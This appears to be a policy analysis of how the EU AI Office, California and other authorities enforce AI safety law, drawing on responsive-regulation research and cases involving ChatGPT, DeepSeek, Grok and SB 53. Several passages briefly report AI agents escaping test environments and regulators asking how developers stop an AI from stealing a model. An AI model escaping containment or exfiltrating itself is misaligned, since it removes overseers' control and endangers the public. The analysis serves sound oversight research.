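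The review also warns about companies that have the required procedures on paper but do not apply them, or whose staff do not understand them. According to Regulatory Frontlines, monitoring, rather than the severe power held in reserve, keeps such firms alert. A developer could easily have a safety framework that it does not apply or that its staff do not understand.

### How well frontier AI fits

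Frontier developers deal with their regulators repeatedly, because there are few developers, they release new models often, and the AI Office talks to them between releases. If they expected this to continue for decades, they would care a lot about their future dealings with regulators. But some think the next few years will decide the race, and the threat of an ordinary sanction later has the least effect on developers who believe this.

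Regulators have a much poorer view of frontier AI developers than they had of the paper mills, which reported their discharges every month. ECO reports that on 6 November, three months after gaining its powers, the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had and which incidents had occurred in Europe. Virkkunen said the companies had filed incident reports, but these did not give the Commission an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

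On paper, the Commission has a good range of middle steps between a first dialogue and a withdrawal, though it has no daily penalty for a company that stalls. But evaluations are hard to carry out often because they tie up scarce experts. If the AI Office can handle only one or two at a time, a third developer may conclude that it won't be evaluated soon.

American authorities have parts of an enforcement pyramid. California's Attorney General can move from a subpoena to a lawsuit, but the last step under SB 53 is a penalty that is credible but that a large developer can easily afford. The Department of Commerce quickly obtained commitments from Anthropic with its June 2026 export order, but suspending two leading models would be too severe a response to a late report, and Commerce has no graduated set of lesser safety sanctions.

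It is harder to say whether developers believe the Commission would take its last step, withdrawing a model from the market. Withdrawing a popular model would disrupt thousands of European businesses, and President Trump has already threatened the EU over its fines on American technology companies. The Commission could make its threat more believable by narrowing it. Article 93 also lets it restrict a model, so it could keep a dangerous feature from new users while existing customers kept the rest of the model. It could also act in the first days after a release, before many businesses have built on the model.

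### How soon should the Commission use its powers?

Shortly before the Commission's powers took effect in August 2026, researchers and civil-society groups urged it in a letter to use them "with confidence and resolve", according to Soares. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and several members of the European Parliament signed what appears to be the same letter, according to CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia whose director also signed. The signatories argued that the credibility of the whole system depends on penalties "being used in appropriate circumstances".

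Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted the AI Office to focus on the few providers of the most capable models and suggested it might start with cyber risks. She also warned against neglecting biological risks and loss of control just because nobody had yet seen a "warning shot".

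This timing has some merit because developers, unlike the paper mills, have no record of past fines from which to judge how strict the regulator is. The first few decisions will therefore probably influence them more than later ones. Regulatory Frontlines likewise reports that a penalty at the start of a relationship can have symbolic value.

A regulator can act early without imposing fines early. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, whose duties for the largest platforms began to apply in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months and later against several other platforms, but fined none of them in the first year. Christoph believes these proceedings made platforms take the law more seriously, but he gives no measurements.

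The European Commission prefers to begin with dialogue, which has advantages besides caution. The AI Office is still learning how developers test and monitor their models, and it depends on their staff to explain. Starting with a difficult case would also be risky. Ayres and Braithwaite warn that a regulator with great powers that it rarely uses is vulnerable to a legal defeat the first time it tries to use them. If the Commission lost its first big case in court, every developer would learn that its most severe powers were weaker than they looked.

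The escapes from test environments could be such a case, because the AI Act exempts much research and testing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that one possible way around this exemption is to treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. No court has ruled on that argument.

If dialogue has no visible next step, a developer may learn that it can keep talking for as long as it likes. Uuk reports that Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament who wanted more staff for the AI Office, complained in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. Uuk also summarises the November open letter that urged EU leaders to ensure full enforcement, with the Commission's information requests leading to evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

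The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. The Commission accepts that it may need its formal powers when dialogue is not enough, and neither letter calls for fines without cause. The two sides disagree about when dialogue has failed, and the Commission has not published a test for that. In August, it sent requests to companies that had stayed out of the informal dialogues, more than 30 of them according to Mondaq. This was a mild form of tit-for-tat, but the requests concerned copyright and transparency rather than dangerous models.

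The Commission could keep its preference for dialogue and still make escalation predictable. It could announce, for example, that a developer will face formal proceedings if its answers still have an unexplained gap after 30 days, but not if it corrects the gap promptly. Developers would then know how to avoid escalation, and officials would find it harder to overlook a favoured company's delays.

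A withheld document, such as the engineer's memo in the running example, would make a better first case than a disputed safety judgment, because the breach is easier to prove. Fining the developer for withholding the memo would also protect the supply of information that every later dialogue depends on. Regulatory Frontlines warns, however, that regulators who focus on escalation may pursue easy cases and avoid hard ones. If the Commission fined companies only for incomplete answers, a developer could send it every document on time and still release a badly tested model.

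## When do severe powers damage cooperation?

Severe powers can make developers less cooperative. A developer may not believe the regulator will use them. If it does, it may stop writing down anything that could support a fine. It may also resent the regulator and lobby against it. Its home government may retaliate, or the developer may keep its models out of the regulator's market. And if officials use a safety power for some other purpose, developers may stop trusting any request backed by that power.

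The evidence for these effects is uneven. The best of it comes from Australian competition law, where researchers surveyed and interviewed the regulated firms.

### Threats that nobody believes

Some sanctions, like taking a television station off the air, are almost always too severe for a regulator to use. *Really responsive regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) gives the example of revoking a major utility's licence.

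Suppose the developer with a turnover of €40 billion expects a four-month EU ban on all its models to cost it €1.3 billion in profit. If it thinks there is only a 5% chance that the Commission would impose the ban after proving a breach, the ban's expected cost is €65 million. A €200 million fine that it considers 50% likely has an expected cost of €100 million, so the fine, a middle step in the enforcement pyramid, deters more.

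Mid-level sanctions help only if officials are willing and able to use them. Baldwin and Black, who studied enforcement by Britain's environment department in 2005, list several reasons why regulators fail to move beyond persuasion. They may lack staff, fear the political consequences or expect no support from the courts. They may also know too little about how a firm has responded to judge whether to escalate.

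Some regulators avoid even a mild step unless they have the evidence for a severe one. Britain's National Audit Office reported that, in some cases, fisheries enforcers would send a written warning only if the evidence would probably stand up in court. If the AI Office worked this way, it would need a winnable case before it could tell a developer that a test looked too easy. The Commission can avoid this by using information requests, which don't require it to suspect a breach.

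Mid-level sanctions cannot replace severe ones in an emergency. Baldwin and Black point out that escalating sanctions step by step may be unsuitable where the risk is potentially catastrophic.

Braithwaite argues that a tougher last resort makes gentle regulation possible, but in *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* (2014) he accepts that this can fail when the last resort is violence. He cites research by Erica Chenoweth and colleagues, who found that peaceful resistance to governments was twice as likely to succeed as armed struggle. Peaceful movements also did worse when they had a violent wing, although his theory implies that the threat of violence should have strengthened them. Fines and market bans aren't violence, so this exception doesn't cover most business regulation, but it does show that adding a harsher sanction can weaken the milder ones.

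### Candour that leads to a fine

A developer decides how much to write down and how hard to look for its own mistakes. If any frank memo could support a fine, managers may tell engineers to raise concerns by phone, ask outside lawyers to run an internal inquiry so that its findings are privileged, or search fewer transcripts for mistakes. Nobody can count the memos that engineers didn't write, so it is hard to tell how often this happens.

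One remedy is to fine a company less if it reports its own breach. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) worked out how large the discount should be. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the full fine is €1.2 billion and the chance of receiving it is 25%. Staying silent then costs the company €300 million on average.

| Fine after a self-report | What the company does | Breaches that the law still deters |
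|---|---|---|
| €1.2 billion, no discount | Stays silent | Those worth up to €300 million |
| €600 million | Stays silent | Those worth up to €300 million |
| Just under €300 million | Reports | Those worth up to almost €300 million |
| €100 million | Reports | Only those worth up to €100 million |

The fine for a reported breach should therefore equal, or be slightly lower than, the full fine multiplied by the chance that a company would receive it if it didn't report. Companies then have almost the same reason to obey the law as before, and the regulator doesn't have to investigate those that report. The regulator also learns about the problem sooner, when there may still be time to limit the harm.

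Kaplow and Shavell add that the discount should shrink as the authority gathers evidence. If a whistleblower's tip raised the chance of a fine to 80%, silence would cost the company €960 million on average, so the discount could fall from €900 million to €240 million. The shrinking discount gives a company a reason to report before its staff do. In EU cartel cases, the first member to report a cartel can escape the fine entirely, so each member has a reason to report before the others. A developer that skipped a test usually has no partners in the breach, so it only has to worry about its own employees reporting first.

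A discount won't persuade companies to report every breach. A company that sees only a 5% chance of a fine expects silence to cost €60 million, so it won't pay €300 million to confess. Companies are therefore least likely to report the breaches they hide best. Kaplow and Shavell add that firms may also fail to report because they underestimate their risk or don't realise they broke a rule, and they think the discounts authorities offer are often too small.

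In their basic model, everyone knows what they have done, but a developer may have to search for its own breaches. Suppose it sees a 20% chance that one of its safeguards has a gap that breaks the law. If it doesn't look, its expected fine is 20% of €300 million, or €60 million. If it looks and reports what it finds, its expected fine is the same, and it also has to pay for the search. If the search costs €5 million, the fine for a reported breach would have to fall below €275 million before looking was worthwhile. Alternatively, the law could require the search and penalise companies that don't carry it out.

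Article 101 of the EU's AI Act does not list self-reporting among the factors the Commission must consider when setting a fine. The Commission could still announce a discount for self-reporting in advance, since it must keep fines proportionate. But the discount would not bind California's Attorney General or a private plaintiff, who might use the same report as evidence. Baldwin and Black warn that firms with several regulators may get confused messages about who wants what. If the Commission encouraged a developer to report everything while California subpoenaed it, the developer would probably follow its lawyers' advice and disclose less.

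### Confidential reporting in aviation

American aviation gives people who report mistakes much stronger protection. In December 1974, an airliner flew into a ridge near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators learned that a crew from another airline had narrowly missed the same ridge six weeks earlier. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached pilots at other airlines.

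The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA began collecting the reports instead in 1976. It has received well over a million, and removes the names before sharing them. A pilot who breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days normally avoids a penalty, although the FAA can still record the violation if it learns of it another way. Accidents, crimes and deliberate violations are not protected.

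AI developers could send reports of near misses to a similar body with no power to punish them. Anonymity would be much harder to protect, because there are thousands of pilots but only a few frontier developers. A report that an agent had broken out of a particular kind of test might identify the company even if it left out the name. Individual engineers would be a little harder to identify, since several people usually work on the same safeguard.

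Airlines can also avoid a fine by promptly disclosing a violation and fixing it. In 2007, Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had flown 46 aircraft without required inspections for cracks. An FAA supervisor let the airline keep flying them for about another week. The FAA later proposed a fine of $10.2 million, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million. A regulator that reduces the penalty for a reported breach should still not let the danger continue.

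### Resentment and the compliance trap

A regulator that can't impose a large enough fine may try to add moral pressure by publicly treating the breach as a serious wrong. According to Parker's *The "Compliance" Trap* (2006), this can make firms more committed to obeying the law, but the approach depends on political support for seeing the breach as wrong.

Without that support, firms tend to see the condemnation as unfair, which probably makes them less compliant in the long run. Large companies may also lobby to weaken the regulator. Parker expects most regulators caught in this "compliance trap" to avoid such a fight by enforcing the law softly, and therefore ineffectively.

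Parker developed the idea by studying how Australia enforced its law against cartels, in which competitors agree to fix prices or divide up a market. Such agreements were normal business in Australia until a 1974 law prohibited them. Allan Fels, who chaired the competition regulator from 1995 to 2003, publicised its cases so energetically that business groups accused him of trial by media. Fels replied that publicity won public support, which protected the regulator from lobbying in private.

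Parker and Nielsen (2011), in *The Fels Effect*, tested these competing views with a survey of 999 large Australian businesses, carried out shortly after Fels left. They could sort 898 of the firms into three groups:

- 46% saw the regulator as threatening and not particularly fair.
- 35% saw it as fairly accommodating but not much of a threat.
- 19% saw it as both strong and fair.

The firms that saw the regulator as strong and fair had the best attitudes towards the law, and did as much practical compliance work as those that felt threatened. The firms that did not feel threatened did less of this work, and their attitudes were no better. So the regulator would not have gained much goodwill by being milder.

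Parker and Nielsen also looked at each opinion separately, taking account of a firm's size, resources, management and past dealings with the regulator. Firms that expected likelier and harsher enforcement were no more inclined to resist the regulator, and felt a stronger duty to obey the law. Firms that considered the regulator unfair, or thought it chased publicity instead of important problems, were more inclined to resist. Firms that found the regulator accommodating were also slightly more inclined to resist.

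These results suggest that unfairness causes more resentment than severity does, but the survey can't prove it. One person per firm answered it, at one point in time, and the factors Parker and Nielsen measured explained little of the variation in attitudes. Firms that had dealt with the regulator in the previous six years did more compliance work but were also more resistant. Enforcement may have made them more resistant, or the regulator may have dealt more with firms that were already resistant.

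Later interviews suggest that people at large companies take enforcement less personally than small-business owners. *Report on Interviews with Civil Respondents in Cartel Cases* (Parker, Haines and colleagues, 2011) draws on interviews with six in-house lawyers and 19 business people who had faced cartel proceedings. Small-business owners were often shocked by how harshly the regulator treated them. Senior people at large companies expected an adversarial game in which both sides play hard. They were also much more willing to accept that cartels deserve criminal penalties, though they tended to blame breaches on rogue employees. Many interviewees found the investigation harder to bear than the penalty.

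Frontier developers resemble the large companies in this respect, so a formal investigation is unlikely to shock their managers. But an engineer who spoke freely in a technical dialogue and then found the conversation cited in a case file would probably say less next time, and might warn colleagues.

### Does tit-for-tat provoke wider opposition?

Responsive regulation is supposed to limit resentment by punishing only firms that fail to cooperate, but officials may not follow the theory, or firms may not notice when they do. Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, asked firms how an agency had reacted to them throughout an investigation. They found little sign that the agency had responded tit-for-tat. Where it did, there was limited evidence that firms' behaviour improved, but not their attitudes. A "restorative" style, which relies on respectful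 dialogue and repairing harm, improved attitudes but not behaviour, so a regulator probably needs both approaches.

Mascini and Van Wijk (2009), in *Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority*, found that firms tended to see inspectors' conduct as more coercive than the inspectors intended. A developer could likewise read a routine letter from the AI Office as the start of an enforcement case, especially if the letter mentioned fines of up to 3% of turnover. The Office could reduce this risk by stating in the letter whether it suspects a breach.

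Punishing one firm can also turn others against the regulator. Drawing on earlier research, Gezelius (2019) hypothesizes in *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* that tit-for-tat is most likely to work where the law matches the moral views of the people it regulates. They would need to support what the law requires, accept the legislature's authority, and agree with how the law assigns blame.

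Frontier AI partly meets these conditions. Most leading developers have signed the EU's Code of Practice, and several wrote safety frameworks before any law required them. But some American companies and politicians dispute the EU's right to regulate American models. Blame could be a particular problem, because the EU can fine a company for negligence. Suppose the Commission fined a developer because its safety team had missed a gap in a filter despite searching carefully. Engineers at other companies might conclude that the same could happen to them and side with the developer. They would have much less sympathy for a company that had hidden a warning.

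Moral support for a law can also grow. In 2001 the Australian regulator began campaigning for criminal penalties for cartels, but the proposal stalled. Parker and colleagues report that the debate revived in 2007, when Visy, one of the country's largest manufacturers, received a record penalty for its part in a cartel and its billionaire chairman publicly apologised. Parliament introduced prison sentences of up to ten years in 2009. A clear case against a large company can therefore help a regulator escape the compliance trap, though the regulator has to survive politically until it finds such a case.

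It is less certain that the prison sentences changed behaviour. In *The war on cartels and the social meaning of deterrence*, Parker (2013) questions the assumption that business people know the law, expect to get caught and decide accordingly. Competition Policy International's *Education Before Enforcement?* reports that the Australian research found weaknesses in the case for criminal penalties, both as a deterrent and as a moral signal.

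### Retaliation by the company's home government

Most leading developers are American, so a European fine can start a trade dispute. Shortly before the Commission gained its AI powers, it announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms. Soares reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price".

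The fine was less than 0.3% of the annual turnover of Google's parent company, although the law allows up to 10%. Retaliation could cost Europe far more than the fine. The EU exported more than €500 billion of goods to the United States in 2024, so an extra 1% tariff on the same volume would come to over €5 billion a year. European carmakers and farmers would bear part of this cost and might press the Commission to back down. The developer could then win without showing that its model was safe.

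Such threats have worked before. In June 2025, Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax within days. The EU has been more resistant. Trump threatened trade action after the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025, but the Commission still announced the €890 million fine the following year. Outsiders can't tell whether the Commission has quietly reduced other fines or dropped cases.

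The Commission can make its decisions harder to dismiss as protectionism by publishing detailed technical reasons, holding European developers such as Mistral to the same standard, and relying on evidence that American experts also accept. It could also point out that the US government itself restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026. These steps would not satisfy a president who objects to any European fine on an American company, but they might help the Commission keep the support of European governments, whose industries would suffer from the tariffs.

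### Withdrawal from the market

A developer can also threaten to leave. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Two days later, he said it had no plans to leave.

A large developer's threat to leave the European market is about as hard to believe as the threat of a permanent ban. Under the earlier assumptions about its European sales, the company in the example would lose €4 billion in profit a year by leaving, more than three times the maximum fine. A small developer with few European customers could leave much more easily.

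Holding back a single product costs less, so companies do it more often. In 2024, Meta withheld new versions of its Llama models that could process images from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. Apple launched its AI features on iPhones in Europe months later than in the United States. Meta's dispute was mainly about data protection and Apple's about competition law, rather than safety.

If a company keeps a model out of the EU, the Commission also loses its main legal means of examining it, because the Act's duties depend on the model reaching the EU market. The model could still harm Europeans, for example if someone elsewhere used it for a cyberattack. This is a good reason to tell developers in advance what evidence they will need, so that uncertainty doesn't keep them away. It isn't a reason to drop the requirement, because the law intends developers to delay a European release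 if they need time to finish a safety test.

### Powers used for other purposes

Officials who can block a dangerous model can also block one because they dislike its answers about a politician, want to give a domestic rival time to catch up, or want an unrelated concession from the company. Developers have had more reason to worry about this since the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a dispute over military use of its models.

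Companies share less when they fear that officials will misuse severe powers. A full list of a model's weaknesses could give officials pretexts for using those powers against the developer. A developer that suspects officials want a pretext will answer each question as narrowly as it can, even if it has nothing to hide.

A few questionable cases can damage a regulator's whole reputation. Parker and Nielsen quote an Australian lawyer who wondered whether the competition regulator chose its cases on principle or for publicity. The lawyer thought a few badly handled cases had undermined the 99% in which the regulator acted appropriately. The survey supports this concern, since firms that doubted the regulator's priorities felt less duty to obey the law and were more resistant.

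Responsive regulation carries a related risk because its penalties depend partly on a firm's attitude. Baldwin and Black cite the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who objects that an uncooperative firm may receive a severe penalty for a minor breach, while a cooperative firm may receive a light one after causing widespread harm. Officials could punish a developer for being uncooperative rather than for the danger it created. They could avoid this by basing most of the penalty on the breach and its possible harm, and only a limited part on cooperation.

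A law can make a power harder to misuse by listing the purposes for which officials may use it and requiring them to publish their reasons. EU courts can annul a decision if an authority used its power for an improper purpose, but the company has to prove that purpose, and officials rarely write it down. Quick court review of the evidence is a stronger safeguard, because the evidence for a pretext is likely to look weak. Officials also have less room for pretexts if the law ties the power to a specific failure, such as a missing test, rather than to a general finding that a model is dangerous, although a specific trigger may not cover an unexpected danger.

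### How companies differ in their attitudes

The same threat can make one company cooperate and another resist. Baldwin and Black draw on research that distinguishes five attitudes towards a regulator: commitment, capitulation, resistance, game-playing and disengagement. A committed developer might report a fault before anyone asks, while one that has capitulated does only what officials tell it to do. A resistant developer openly opposes the regulator. A game-player looks for gaps in the rules, for instance by training a model with slightly less computing power than the legal threshold. A disengaged developer ignores the regulator.

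Braithwaite later adapted his theory to such differences. As Baldwin and Black describe it, officials should still begin by negotiating, but their next step should depend on the firm. Well-meaning firms should get more dialogue, calculating firms should face deterrence, and incompetent or irrational ones should lose their licences.

Officials can easily put a company in the wrong category, and one company can fit several. A developer's safety team may be committed while its lawyers game the rules and its lobbyists resist. Baldwin and Black also stress that competition, profits and company culture shape a firm's behaviour, often more than the regulator does. A developer that is losing customers to a faster rival may start cutting corners even though its relations with the AI Office haven't changed.

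Studying each firm's attitude takes time, which is a serious obstacle for a regulator that oversees thousands of firms. An AI regulator oversees so few that it could keep a detailed record of how each one has behaved.

### Telling bad faith from honest disagreement

A developer that disputes an official's judgment may be right, because methods for testing models are immature and its staff may understand the model better than the official does. But Parker and Nielsen warn that powerful companies can cynically use complaints about unfairness to weaken an effective regulator. Officials can't know a company's motives, so they have to look at what it does.

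| What officials can observe | More likely honest disagreement | More likely bad faith |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The company shares the data and disputes what it means | It withholds the data that would settle the dispute |
| Timing | It criticised the test before seeing the result | It found fault with the test only after failing it |
| Consistency | Its internal messages make the same argument | Its staff privately accept the regulator's point |
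| Openness to correction | It states what result would change its mind | It finds a new objection whenever officials answer the last one |
| Conduct during the dispute | It accepts a temporary limit on the disputed feature | It hurries to release the model more widely |

Hiring lawyers, arguing forcefully and going to court don't belong in the table, because honest companies do these things too. A court case over what Article 55 requires could help other developers by clarifying the law.

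In the running example, the developer claimed that its in-house tests were as good as the outside tests it had promised. It may have believed this, but it could have told the AI Office before the release and sent the engineer's memo with an explanation of why it thought the engineer was wrong. Withholding the memo is a much worse sign than skipping the outside tests.

Some signs of bad faith are stronger evidence than others. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a developer is acting in bad faith. If 50% of bad-faith developers and 30% of honest ones answer a request late, a late answer raises the chance only to 29%. If 50% of bad-faith developers withhold a document that the request clearly covers, but only 5% of honest ones leave it out by mistake, a missing document raises the chance to 71%. Officials won't know the actual percentages, but they can ask how often an honest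 company would do the same.

Officials can also learn more from how the developer responds to an offer. They might offer to drop the disputed part of the case if the model passes the test in question, run by outsiders within two weeks and under strict confidentiality. A developer that trusts its results has little to lose by accepting. If it refuses because it distrusts the testers, officials can ask which testers it would accept.

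## What happened when authorities acted against AI companies?

By early December 2026, no authority appeared to have fined a frontier developer, or taken a model off the market, for breaking an AI safety law. California's law has applied for only eleven months, and the European Commission has had its powers for four. Privacy and media regulators have more experience, having acted against three well-known chatbots since 2023. In most of these cases, the company made some changes and its service was back within weeks.

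| Case | Duty at issue | Power used | Company's response | Time and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy and ChatGPT, 2023 | Privacy | Order to stop using Italians' data | Left Italy, then negotiated | Back after 4 weeks, with new privacy settings |
| Italy and ChatGPT, 2024 | Privacy | €15 million fine | Sued | A court annulled the fine after 15 months |
| Italy and DeepSeek, 2025 | Privacy | Order to stop using Italians' data | Denied that EU law applied | Order after 2 days; no known settlement with the privacy authority |
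| South Korea and DeepSeek, 2025 | Privacy | Recommendation to suspend downloads | Agreed | Back after 10 weeks, with changes |
| Three Asian countries and Grok, 2026 | Sexual images | National blocks | Restricted its image tools | Blocks lifted after about 1 to 3 weeks |
| EU and X, over Grok, 2026 | Reducing risks on the platform | Formal investigation | Had already restricted the tools | Opened within weeks of the scandal |
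| California and OpenAI, SB 53 complaint | Following its own framework | None in public | Disputed the complaint | No known case after 10 months |
| EU and over 30 AI companies | Safety, copyright, transparency | Information requests | Leading developers replied | Replies under review 11 weeks later |
| EU and the July 2026 incidents | Managing and reporting risks | Talks, then information requests | Gave briefings, documents and replies | No formal proceedings after 4 months |
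| California and OpenAI, July 2026 incident | Public nuisance, unfair competition | Subpoena, then lawsuit | Disputes the claims | Lawsuit after 4 months |
| Pentagon and Anthropic | None; a dispute over military uses | Supply-chain risk label | Sued | An appeals court upheld the label after 6 months |

### Italy and ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a software fault showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. Ten days later, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for training on it, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked Italian users and refunded its subscribers there.

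The Garante and OpenAI spoke by video within a week. On 11 April the Garante set out what OpenAI had to do, most of it by the end of the month, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April. By then OpenAI had explained its use of data more fully, given people a form for objecting to the use of their data in training, and begun asking Italian users to confirm their age. It said it could not yet correct false statements the model made about people, and offered to delete them instead. The Garante let the service return anyway and gave OpenAI several more months to introduce proper age checks.

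Italy's ban on ChatGPT reduced programmers' output only briefly. Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. Italians also made greater use of tools for bypassing blocks. A national ban on an online service may therefore reduce its use less than officials expect.

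The case then slowed down. The Garante formally accused OpenAI of privacy violations in January 2024 and fined it €15 million that December, an amount it said took the company's cooperation into account. OpenAI said the fine was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the relevant period, and sued. A Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026, three years after the ban, leaving Italy with a better privacy notice but no payment from OpenAI.

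OpenAI had good commercial reasons for negotiating over the ban and challenging the fine in court. It was losing users every day it was offline, and it could not return until it satisfied the Garante. Challenging the fine cost it little more than legal fees.

### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot became popular worldwide within days. Privacy authorities in Italy and South Korea asked the company what it did with users' data and got very different answers.

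The Garante sent its questions on 28 January and allowed 20 days for a reply. DeepSeek answered almost immediately that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. But EU privacy law covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. On 30 January, the Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores, but the website still worked for many users, at least at first. The Garante had little leverage over a company with no office in the EU.

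South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission wrote to DeepSeek on 31 January. DeepSeek appointed a local representative, admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law, and accepted a recommendation to suspend new downloads from 15 February. People who already had the app could keep using it. The commission found that DeepSeek had sent users' data, including their prompts, abroad without their consent. DeepSeek stopped sending prompts to a company affiliated with ByteDance, revised its privacy policy, and returned to Korean app stores on 28 April.

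The Korean authority may have done better because it was gentler. It left existing users alone and gave DeepSeek time to admit its mistake. But DeepSeek had also just lost access to the Italian app stores when the Korean letter arrived, and may have wanted to avoid a second ban. DeepSeek also became more cooperative in Italy later. When the Italian competition authority objected that DeepSeek did not clearly warn users about false answers, the company offered commitments, and the authority closed that case without a fine.

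DeepSeek had also published its model's weights, so anyone in Italy or South Korea could still run a copy or use one that another company hosted. Acting against DeepSeek therefore could not have kept the model itself out of either country.

### Grok in Asia and Europe

Around New Year 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, to create large numbers of sexualised images of real people, including children. Many of the images appeared on X, Musk's social network. Malaysia's communications regulator sent X two notices and considered the replies inadequate because they relied mainly on users to report abuse. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia blocked it the next day, and the Philippines followed within the week.

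X limited image generation to paying subscribers on 9 January. A few days later it announced that Grok would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothes. The Philippines and Malaysia lifted their blocks within two weeks of imposing them. Indonesia lifted its own on 1 February and warned that it could block Grok again.

The fix was incomplete. Reuters journalists gave Grok photos of one another and told it that the people in them did not consent to sexualised images. Grok still produced such images in 45 of 55 attempts in mid-January, after the new restrictions, and in 29 of 43 later that month. Its public account on X had mostly stopped producing them. The journalists were in the United States and Britain, so Grok may have behaved differently in Asia. Even so, the tests suggest that an authority should check a company's fix before lifting a block.

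British and Californian authorities added to the pressure on X by opening investigations in the same week as the Asian blocks, so it is impossible to say how much each one contributed. The European Commission opened a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act later in January, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) recounts. Such cases can be slow. An earlier one against X opened in December 2023 and led to its first fine, of €120 million, two years later.

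EU legislators moved faster. According to Help Net Security, they banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, less than a year after the scandal, and lets regulators rely on a specific prohibition instead of a general duty to reduce risks.

### How far these cases apply to frontier safety

Italy, South Korea and the three countries that blocked Grok suspended or blocked all or part of a service a total of six times. In five of those cases, the company made changes and the service returned. The closest American case, the June 2026 export order against two Anthropic models, ended in much the same way after less than three weeks. So blocking a service doesn't always stop a company from cooperating, and may prompt it to do so.

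Six cases are too few to establish how often such actions succeed. If they were a random and independent sample, five successes out of six would be compatible with a true success rate from about 36% to more than 99%. Three of the six concern the same chatbot in the same month, so they are not independent. Regulators may also have settled many other disputes privately, without a ban.

The breaches in these cases were unusually easy to see. The Garante could read OpenAI's privacy notice, and anyone could find Grok's images on X. A regulator usually needs a developer's records or a whistleblower to learn that the developer has skipped a safety test. A company that expects a ban may be less willing to hand over its records, but none of these cases tested this.

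The remedies were also fairly easy to carry out. If the Commission withdrew the model in the running example until outsiders had tested it for help with biological weapons, the developer could arrange the tests within weeks, and the case might go much as ChatGPT's did in Italy. But if the tests found that the model did give such help, and nobody knew how to reliably prevent this, the developer might have to keep the model off the market for months. It would then have much more to gain from fighting the order.

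### A complaint under SB 53

The first public allegation under California's SB 53 came weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first of its models that it treated as having "high" cybersecurity capability. Within days, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework. The group argued that the framework required safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself at that capability level, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

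OpenAI called the wording of its framework ambiguous. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also act on its own for long periods, and that its tests suggested this model could not. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it does not appear to have brought a case over the complaint since. It did sue OpenAI in November, but over the Hugging Face break-in and under older laws.

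Publication worked as the legislature intended, because an outside group could compare OpenAI's framework with its release documents in a few days. But only the Attorney General's office could take the complaint further. To win, the office would have had to show that its reading of a sentence OpenAI had written was better than OpenAI's, and the penalty would have been small. OpenAI could also rewrite the sentence before its next release.

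### The AI Office's first requests

In March 2026, before the European Commission's powers took effect, an official said that some smaller companies had been forthcoming but larger ones hesitated to share information with the Commission, including the training-data summaries that the AI Act already required (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

By May, OpenAI had offered the EU access to its cybersecurity model, according to CNA's *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cybersecurity model*, while Anthropic had met the Commission four or five times without discussing access. Anthropic later offered the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to its Mythos model, according to Agence Europe. The approach of August may have encouraged both companies, but they also had commercial reasons to present their new models as useful for cyber defence.

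Sources give three dates for the AI Office's first formal requests. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, gives 24 August, and Mondaq gives 29 August. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the Commission announced them on 1 September. The earliest date is the most likely, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week. The 29th was the Saturday of the weekend when Commissioner Virkkunen posted about the requests on LinkedIn.

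Besides the questions about copyright and training data, the Commission sent some developers of the most advanced models a separate set about safety. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how the developers prevented people or an AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with the evaluators' advice, and how they monitored models after release.

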